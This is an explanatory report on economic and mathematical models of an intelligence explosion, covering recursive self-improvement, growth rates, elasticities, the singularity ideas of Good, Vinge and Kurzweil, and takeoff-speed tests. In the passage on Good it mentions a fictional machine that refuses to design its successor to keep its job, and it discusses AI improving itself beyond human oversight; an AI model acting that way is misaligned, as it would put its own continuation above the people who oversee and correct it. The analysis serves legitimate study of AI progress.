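# Economic Models of an Intelligence Explosion and the Question of a Discontinuity

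## Self-improvement and the arithmetic of growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do that research faster, and capability grows at an increasing rate. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. Economists later studied it using growth models that they had built for whole economies. Their two main questions are whether progress speeds up when AI does AI research and, if it does, whether the change would be gradual enough to follow from year to year or could come suddenly.

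AI already does a good part of this research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. By August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though it did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). At its rival OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, Udinmwen reported in November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). People at both companies still choose what to work on. It is harder to establish how much faster the research goes as a result. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks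 of advanced AI, addresses this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Everyone agrees that it involves AI capabilities feeding back into the making of more capable AI, but people differ on how much feedback the term requires. Two economists classified the ways people use it in a note that METR published. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback at all. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential, which means roughly that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

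Even one author can use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in more than one way. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects some sixty years of definitions, including a June 2026 newsletter in which Clark allowed two versions: a "maximalist" one, where the AI designs its successor by itself, and a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of the AI companies begins to compound. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) probably uses the term most broadly, to cover everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including gains that soon fizzle out.

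These are different properties, and a company could have one without the others. A laboratory with no human researchers, where each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that progress slows down, would count as RSI for Favaro and Clark but not for Lambert. The reverse is true of a laboratory where people still pick every research direction but AI help makes the growth rate rise year after year. The wording matters because companies now state policy in these terms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote for Anthropic that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

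Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gave up on RSI as a technical term and used four others.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Nearly every technology has one. For example, engineers use computers to design computer chips, but people don't generally think this alone leads to explosive growth.

*R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. The term refers only to AI's ability, so a company might still employ people after that point because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

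*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up, even if outside inputs such as human labour and computing power do not grow. Acceleration that happens only because a company keeps buying more chips does not count.

These economists use *intelligence explosion* to mean capability going to infinity in finite time. This is much stricter than the ordinary meaning, which is only that capability escalates rapidly.

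This report keeps the four separate because people tend to treat one as implying the next. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Whether one follows depends on quantities that take a little arithmetic to define.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage each year. It grows superexponentially when it eventually outpaces every exponential, which requires its percentage growth rate to rise without limit. Here are three quantities that all start at 100 and gain 10 in the first year.

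| After | Linear: 10 more each year | Exponential: 10% more each year | Superexponential: 10% more, then 20%, then 30%, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 150 | 161 | 360 |
| 10 years | 200 | 259 | 6,704 |
| 20 years | 300 | 673 | about 73 million |

The three quantities are almost identical after one year, noticeably different on close inspection after five, and vastly different after twenty. The superexponential quantity is finite in every year, no matter how far the table is extended. Some superexponential curves, however, pass every finite level before a fixed date, which is called singular growth.

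Doubling time is often easier to think with than a percentage. At a constant growth rate *g* per year, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or roughly 70 divided by the percentage for small rates. A quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing 10% a year doubles in about 7.3. Months are a better unit for things that grow as fast as AI does. According to Anthropic, the length of software task that AI models can reliably complete rose from about an hour and a half in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later. That eightfold rise is three doublings in twelve months, which gives a doubling time of four months.

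The same measure previously doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, so its growth rate has risen. But growth is superexponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. The drop from seven months to four is not enough, because the doubling time could now stay at four months indefinitely, which would be exponential growth at a faster rate.

### Production functions and elasticities

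Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. Take a made-up research laboratory whose monthly output of results is the square root of its researchers multiplied by its computers:

output = √(researchers × computers)

With 100 researchers and 100 computers, the laboratory produces 100 results a month. With 200 researchers and the same 100 computers, it produces 141, and with 300 researchers it produces 173. The first extra hundred researchers add 41 results and the next hundred add only 32, because they all share the same computers. This pattern is called diminishing returns to one input. If the laboratory doubles both its researchers and its computers, its output doubles.

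An elasticity measures such responses as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. For output *Y* and input *X*, it is (∂*Y*/∂*X*) × (*X*/*Y*). In the laboratory above, one percent more researchers yields about half a percent more results, so the elasticity is 0.5. This is also the exponent on researchers in the formula, since a square root is a power of one half. Elasticities have no units because they compare percentages with percentages, so one can compare the effect of more chips with the effect of more staff.

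The elasticity that matters most here is an odd one, since its input and its output are the same thing at different moments. Let *A* stand for the level of a technology. How does the speed at which *A* improves depend on how high *A* already is? Better technology might help people find the next improvement. It might also mean that they have already found the easy ones, which is diminishing returns again, but over time and not across a crowded laboratory. Many models put this in one line:

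speed of improvement = *k* × *A*ʳ

Here *k* is a constant and *r* is the elasticity. Suppose *A* is growing at 10% a year and then doubles.

- If *r* is 0.5, the speed of improvement is 1.41 times what it was. But *A* is twice as large, so the growth rate has fallen to 7.1%.
- If *r* is 1, speed has doubled along with *A*, and the growth rate is still 10%.
- If *r* is 1.5, speed is 2.83 times what it was, and the growth rate has risen to 14.1%.

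The dividing line is therefore *r* = 1. Below it, growth continues, but the percentage growth rate falls toward zero (at *r* = 0, growth is linear). At exactly one, growth is exponential. Economists call this case a knife-edge because even the slightest change in *r* ends exponential growth. Above one, each gain raises the growth rate, and if this happens without outside help, it is the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues define. They caution against treating *r* as a constant, because it can exceed one for a while and then fall, producing a temporary growth spurt.

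### When one input can replace another

Elasticities measure how much increasing one input helps when the others are held fixed. To judge how long that help lasts as the input becomes abundant, economists use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips, and a company responds by using 5% more chips per researcher, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.5.

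Left and right shoes are the textbook case of perfect complements, inputs that cannot replace each other and so have an elasticity of substitution of zero. Someone with ten of each who gets ninety more left shoes still has only ten pairs. A driver can use either of two brands of the same petrol, so the brands are close to perfect substitutes, which have an infinite elasticity.

Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between. A standard formula covers the whole range: output = (½*a*^ρ + ½*b*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *a* and *b* are the two inputs and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). One unit of each input gives one unit of output. If the first input then becomes a hundred times as plentiful while the second stays fixed, the new output depends on the elasticity of substitution.

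| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a hundredfold rise in one input | Ceiling if that input grows for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |
| infinite | 50.5 | none |

The threshold for the elasticity of substitution is again one. Below one, the scarce input is a bottleneck that limits output no matter how much of the plentiful input is added. At one or above, more of the plentiful input always raises output, though in some cases by less and less. Whether the elasticity for a pair of research inputs is 0.5 or 1 can therefore make a large difference. If one input increases a hundredfold, output doubles in the first case and increases tenfold in the second.

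Human attention may be becoming a scarce input of this kind. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### What goes into AI progress

The inputs to AI progress are researchers, three uses of computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithmic efficiency. In the models, "researchers" usually means human scientists and engineers, with AI agents counted separately.

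Training compute is the calculation used to adjust a model's internal numbers to fit its training data. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test ideas and never become part of a released product. Outsiders tend to underestimate how much of it there is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, so in a research laboratory it determines how many AI agents can work at once and for how long. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

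Data means the text, code and other material that a model learns from.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better method reaches the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Between 2019 and 2026, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at its basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling of efficiency roughly every nine months. Efficiency multiplies with hardware, so ten times the chips with ten times the efficiency can do the work of a hundred times the chips. Unlike chips, efficiency comes from research itself, which is why the feedback models depend on it.

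In this loop, researchers and AI agents use experimental compute to find better algorithms. Those algorithms, together with training compute and data, produce more capable models, which then work as better agents. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and that 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 0.3% faster. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Suppose also that the level of efficiency directly affects how fast the next improvements come, apart from its effect through the agents, and that this adds 0.3. The total is 0.9, which is below one, so the growth rate falls if staff, chips and data are held fixed. If the agents become slightly more useful, so that 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 0.4% faster, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises with the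 same fixed inputs.

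## What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil meant by the singularity

I. J. Good's case for an intelligence explosion had no elasticities in it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made it in two sentences near the start of a long paper about how brains and machines might store meaning. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
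2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person. It almost guarantees that the machine can improve on itself, since people are worse designers and they managed to build it. An explosion does not follow from this, and Good offered no argument that it would. As Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good left it implicit that the process repeats. Even endless repetition is not enough. Suppose human designers score 1 and the first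 ultraintelligent machine scores 2. If that machine builds one that scores 2.5, which builds one that scores 2.75, and every gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never reach 3. If each machine is instead twice as good as the last but takes twice as long to design, the scores rise along a straight line. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no estimate of how quickly improvements get harder to find, which he needed to support that claim.

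Good came closest to an estimate when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That would be an enormous return on the extra money. But he gave no reason for the figure, and it covers only the step from ordinary human ability to the first ultraintelligent machine, with which the explosion is supposed to begin.

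Good allowed that the process could start gradually. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Another writer had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, so Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, though he was unsure whether its value would be positive.

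The idea was a little older than the paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists a 1959 text in which Good described the explosion before he named it, and a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

### Vinge and the limit of prediction

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for his friend the mathematician, recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase, so it does not establish which of the two men used the word, and it does not mention thinking machines.

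In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that von Neumann had been talking about normal progress and had left out superhuman intelligence. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Most of these depend on computer hardware, and he based his predicted date largely on its steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

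Vinge expected rapid progress by analogy with the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, and would create still more intelligent minds in even less time. This adds a shrinking interval between generations to Good's argument, but Vinge did not show that the interval would shrink either.

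Vinge added that the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded", and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt an "opaque wall" across the future. To explain why, he distinguished *weakly* superhuman minds, which are human-like but run very fast, from *strongly* superhuman minds, which differ from human minds in quality, as human minds differ from dogs' minds. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. If strongly superhuman minds run the future, people are as badly placed to foresee it as dogs are to foresee human affairs.

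Vinge's essay does make forecasts about the world after the singularity. He predicted that strongly superhuman beings would communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, and that they would copy and merge parts of themselves. It seems fairer to read him as doubting detailed forecasts than as ruling out all of them, though his later notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), lean the other way. In them he asked whether anyone had learned more about the world after the singularity, answered "no", and kept the window of 2005 to 2030.

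### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at his singularity by extending curves. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that evolution uses the products of each stage to build the next, and that technology is evolution continued by other means. Both therefore speed up. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. (A smoothly doubling pace gives nearer 15,000. The higher figure comes from crediting each decade with the pace reached at its end.)

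Kurzweil's best data were on the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, in 49 famous calculators and computers of the 20th century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such growth is superexponential but remains finite at every date.

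Kurzweil described the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but he made clear that it would look like a rupture only to observers. Mathematically, he wrote, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates remain finite. He later discussed with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec some of Moravec's equations, in which knowledge becomes infinite on a fixed date. According to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010), Kurzweil thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential.

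Kurzweil also disagreed with Vinge about whether people can foresee life after the singularity. He wrote that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about it. He expected humans to merge with their machines, so that the later intelligence would still belong to human civilization. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) accordingly defines the singularity as a "future period" of very fast and irreversible change, whereas Vinge described an event. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) dates it to 2045, as does the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

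A steadily doubling curve has no point where it turns vertical, so a date such as Kurzweil's 2045 can only mark when the curve crosses some chosen threshold. Kurzweil wrote of a "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but on a chart with a linear scale the curve looks flat and then nearly vertical wherever the chart ends. The 2001 essay dates several thresholds, including 2049 for when $1,000 would buy as much computing as all human brains together perform.

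### Where the three readings contradict each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sides with Good, was annoyed that people mixed these ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating change** (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let forecasters date new technologies fairly precisely, AI included.
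- **Event horizon** (Vinge). The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the present. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what such a mind would do you would have to be at least as smart.
- **Intelligence explosion** (Good and Yudkowsky). The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

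The strong explosion claim uses the arithmetic of nuclear chain reactions. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, one improvement yields ten in total, including the first, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. Yudkowsky gave no measurement that would put this number above one, so the gap in Good's argument remains, but it now concerns only the value of that number.

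Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other but the strong claims conflict. Someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. If Vinge is right, this person is trying to predict the actions of minds that no human can predict. If Good is right, the forecast is too slow, because research by minds that run at the speed of transistors should outpace the old trend. Good's explosion also conflicts with Vinge's horizon, since the claim that intelligence will race up to the physical limits is itself a prediction about what lies past the horizon.

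Some of this conflict goes away if we distinguish between predicting a mind's actions and predicting their results. A spectator who played far worse chess than the computer Deep Blue could not have named its next move, but could have bet sensibly that it would win. Similarly, we might be unable to predict what superhuman minds will do but still predict fairly well what they will achieve. Vinge's core claim is compatible with this view if we drop the word "absolutely".

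Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use. One is self-improving technology in general, with or without AI. Another is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as machines succeeding humanity. A third is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's. The forecaster Theodore Modis and others use the word for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and begins to slow. A fourth is literal infinity, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. Sandberg adds that any of these could be local, where one small group takes off, or global, where the whole economy does, and that the timescale could range from that of computers to that of history.

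The simplest model he reviews is what he calls linear takeover. Machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. For a long time it is far below the human level and few people notice it. Then it crosses the rather narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one, and keeps rising. People would be astonished, even though the rate of progress had not changed. Vinge's condition, that minds greater than human exist, can therefore be met without the kind of explosion Good described.

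### Twenty years of doubling

A simple hypothetical example shows how the readings differ. Suppose the output of AI research doubles every year for twenty years. It ends up about a million times larger, but its growth is only exponential.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Does this history count? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Good's explosion | Perhaps | Whether machines surpass people at all intellectual work and design their own successors |
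| Vinge's event | Perhaps | Whether greater-than-human minds appear |
| Kurzweil's period | Probably | Whether the research transforms human life |
| Yudkowsky's strong claim | No | Progress still takes a year to double and never drops to the timescale of transistors |
| Modis's inflexion point | Not yet | Growth has not begun to slow |
| Mathematical singularity | No | Output is finite in every year |

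Kurzweil would be the most willing to call this history a singularity. Under his law, the pace of progress doubles every decade and so only quadruples in twenty years, which is far slower than in this history. But even he would want to see results outside the laboratory. Research output is an input to capability, and if ideas get harder to find fast enough, a millionfold increase in research could produce only a modest increase in what AI can do. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines the singularity as an event or phase that radically changes human civilization. This academic definition also requires results outside the laboratory, but it specifies little about how the change comes about.

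If, in the twelfth year of this story, AI systems overtake the best people at every kind of intellectual work and begin to design their successors, Vinge would say the singularity has happened. Good would agree once the machines had left people far behind. But the growth curve is the same as before, with no bend in the twelfth year, so no one could tell from a chart of research output whether either man's singularity had happened.

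### The dispute over Kurzweil's charts

Historical data can support or refute Kurzweil's version of the singularity, because his law depends on a trend already under way. Sandberg doubts that historical trends can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to develop from an existing trend.

Kurzweil's evidence includes a list of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, that come closer and closer together. The data came from Modis, who had collected evolutionary turning points from many sources and estimated how much complexity each one added. A large S-curve fitted these estimates best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis then criticized Kurzweil's methods, disputed the general assumption that technology is accelerating, and questioned whether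 the data were independent.

Neither man could learn much from such a list, because the way people make lists produces apparent acceleration by itself. People remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, as Sandberg points out, and they can easily pick milestones that fit their expectations. If somebody lists one great event from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps shrink tenfold each time, and progress seems to accelerate towards the present. A historian with the same habits in 1800 would have drawn the same chart, with progress accelerating towards 1800.

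The computing data are better because they are measurements of speed and price. The objection to Kurzweil's use of them is that he may have mistaken the lower part of an S-curve for an exponential. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it grows at 90%. With noisy data, the two curves are therefore hard to distinguish until quite late.

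Kurzweil accepted that every individual technology follows an S-curve, and that Moore's law does too. He argued that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each did, and that the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. He conceded that matter and energy set a final limit, but thought we would not reach it this century. Computing has changed technologies at least four times and kept improving, which supports his argument, but these are four cases from one industry, chosen because it did so well. They don't guarantee that the next technology will be ready in time, or that medicine or energy will behave as computing did.

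### The dates so far

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century. Nobody did, and as of December 2026 no AI system meets his definition, though some outdo people at particular kinds of intellectual work. His prediction of the design was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would work in parallel and learn the meaning of language through positive and negative reinforcement. This is close to a modern language model, except for the tiny radio transmitters he thought might connect the neurons.

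Vinge's forecast runs to 2030. He also wrote that if the singularity were never going to come, hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. The clock speeds of single processors did level off at about that time, but manufacturers made more processors work in parallel, and the computing used to train AI kept growing fast. The sign he described has mostly not appeared. This is weak evidence for his forecast, because plentiful hardware was only one of the conditions it depended on.

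Kurzweil made predictions precise enough to check. He put the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. The fastest ones did so in about 2012. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. A leading graphics card of that year, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600, or close to $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performed roughly 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second, and about eight times as many in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. His prediction was 30 to 240 times higher, a gap of five to eight doublings. Computing power per dollar kept growing, but more slowly than he expected, and with no sign that its doubling time was still shrinking, as a double exponential requires.

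Kurzweil's forecasts about software have held up better. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and large language models arrived at the end of that decade. They were not built by copying the design of the human brain, the route he found most compelling, and nobody has built the blood-cell-sized robots he expected to scan brains from the inside by 2030. In the 2024 book he still expected human-level AI by 2029.

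The date of one forecast of literal infinity has already passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It had matched the historical figures well, but population stopped following it after about 1970.

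## Jumps, accelerations and vertical asymptotes

Von Foerster's curve for world population rises faster and faster, without a jump, until the date on which it reaches infinity. In arguments about AI, people have used "discontinuity" for growth like this and for three other things.

A *jump in level* is a sudden rise above the earlier trend, after which growth may continue as before. A *lasting change in growth rate* moves a quantity from one exponential to a faster one. People have also meant *superexponential growth* or its extreme form, *singular growth*, where the curve approaches a vertical asymptote at a fixed date. The four invented quantities below all start at 100 and gain 10 in the first year.

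| After | Jump: 10% a year, but doubles overnight at the end of year 3 | Change of rate: 10% a year for three years, then 30% | Superexponential: 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on | Singular: 1,100 divided by the years left until year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 years | 322 | 225 | 360 | 183 |
| 10 years | 519 | 835 | 6,704 | 1,100 |
| 11 years | 571 | 1,086 | about 14,100 | past every finite level |

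Only the first quantity jumps from one value to another, so it is clearest to keep "discontinuity" for that case. The singular quantity looks the least dramatic for quite a while. It is the smallest of all after five years, and a sixth the size of the superexponential one after ten.

A natural unit for the size of a jump is years of progress at the earlier trend. At 10% a year, the overnight doubling in the table equals 7.3 years of ordinary progress. However, fast progress can look like a jump if people measure it rarely. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), considers the case where AI makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the old rate. Someone who checks once a year would see ten years of progress at a time, but daily checks would show no jump, only ten days' worth of progress each day.

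### How fast counts as fast

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff in his scheme takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are usually vague, so two people can agree on every event and still disagree about when the takeoff began and ended.

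Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in which a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today. AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to the past, looking for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. This appears to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

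This test does not detect singular growth. Suppose world output always doubles in half the time left before the asymptote, as in the last column of the table. It begins a four-year doubling eight years before the asymptote and completes it four years before. The first one-year doubling begins only two years before the asymptote, so this growth would count as a slow takeoff even though output approaches infinity.

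The test can also fail in the other direction. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI part quadruples every year and the rest stays at 100. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when the AI part reaches 50, and takes the total from 150 to 300. In the four years before that, the total rose only from about 100 to 150. Under Christiano's test, this counts as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at the same percentage rate throughout and was just too small to notice at first.

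Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, measures abilities instead of output. He measures the time between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Three years is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but people have called Davidson's forecast a "slow takeoff" because it contains no jump.

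### When each gain speeds up the next

The simplest equation for feedback, which appeared earlier in words, is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ʳ

where d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which the technology improves, and *r* weighs the help that better technology gives to research against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An *r* above one makes the growth rate rise with *A*, and it has a less obvious effect too: *A* reaches infinity on a definite date.

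Doubling times explain why. If *r* is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever *A* does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The singular quantity in the table takes 5.5 years to double, then 2.75, then about 1.4, and the total never exceeds 11 years, however many doublings follow. Doubling times shrink more slowly when *r* is smaller. At 1.1, each is about 7% shorter than the last, but their total is still finite.

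If the initial growth rate is *g*, the asymptote comes after 1/((*r* − 1)*g*) years. At an initial rate of 10% a year, that is 10 years for *r* = 2, 100 years for *r* = 1.1 and 1,000 years for *r* = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked through these cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then found that lowering the exponent towards one delays the singularity but never removes it.

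Growth of this kind can begin without any jump. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) assumed that AI's growth rate is proportional to the intelligence of whoever designs it. While people design it, the rate is constant. Once AI matches human intelligence, it takes over the design work and *r* becomes 2. Because both designers are equally intelligent at that point, neither the level of AI nor its growth rate jumps. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, it catches up after ten years and reaches infinity 2.2 years later. These dates mean little because Kendiukhov used processor speed as a crude proxy for intelligence. But growth in the first ten years is exactly exponential, so someone who observed only that period could not tell that it would later accelerate.

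Sandberg quotes economists who ruled out *r* above one because knowledge cannot become infinite by a fixed date. They also ruled out *r* below one, because knowledge would then have started from zero at some past date, and this left them with exact exponential growth. Sandberg replies that no model has to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. An equation with an asymptote could describe AI well over many orders of magnitude and then fail.

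### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

With this equation, any growth that is faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. It would be easy to conclude that the two always go together, but they don't. Consider

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A* × log *A*

The growth rate is now *k* log *A*, so each doubling of *A* adds a fixed amount to it, whereas with *r* = 2 each doubling would multiply it by a fixed factor. If the first doubling takes a year, later ones take roughly half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) has no upper limit, so *A* never reaches infinity in a finite time. It grows as a double exponential.

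In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote the growth of world knowledge *W* as d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W* and explained the second term as a network effect. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but less than doubles. Kurzweil assumed that the value per user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, so the value of the whole network grows as *n* log *n*. Bob Metcalfe, an inventor of the Ethernet network standard, had put it at *n*², and a squared term in the growth equation gives *r* = 2 and an asymptote. Whether the equation makes knowledge infinite on a certain date therefore depends on how much value one more user adds. Kurzweil did not measure this. He supported his choice only with his doubt that finite matter and energy could hold infinite knowledge and his view that past trends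 fit a double exponential.

He also derived the double exponential a second way, by assuming that the resources people devote to computing grow at a steady rate, independent of knowledge, and multiply its effect. Sandberg asks why those resources should not grow faster as knowledge grows. Any such feedback raises the effective exponent above one and brings back the vertical asymptote.

Ord thinks *A* log *A* is plausible if *A* counts AI researchers and each is slightly more productive in a larger community, though he calls the range of such functions narrow. *A* log *A* is close to functions that give singular growth, since squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a vertical asymptote, as Moravec found. Multiplying *A* log *A* by log log *A* instead gives a triple exponential, which has no asymptote.

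A single condition sorts all of these cases. Write the speed of improvement as any function *f*(*A*). Climbing a small distance takes that distance divided by the speed, so the time needed for the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ is

time to infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to ∞

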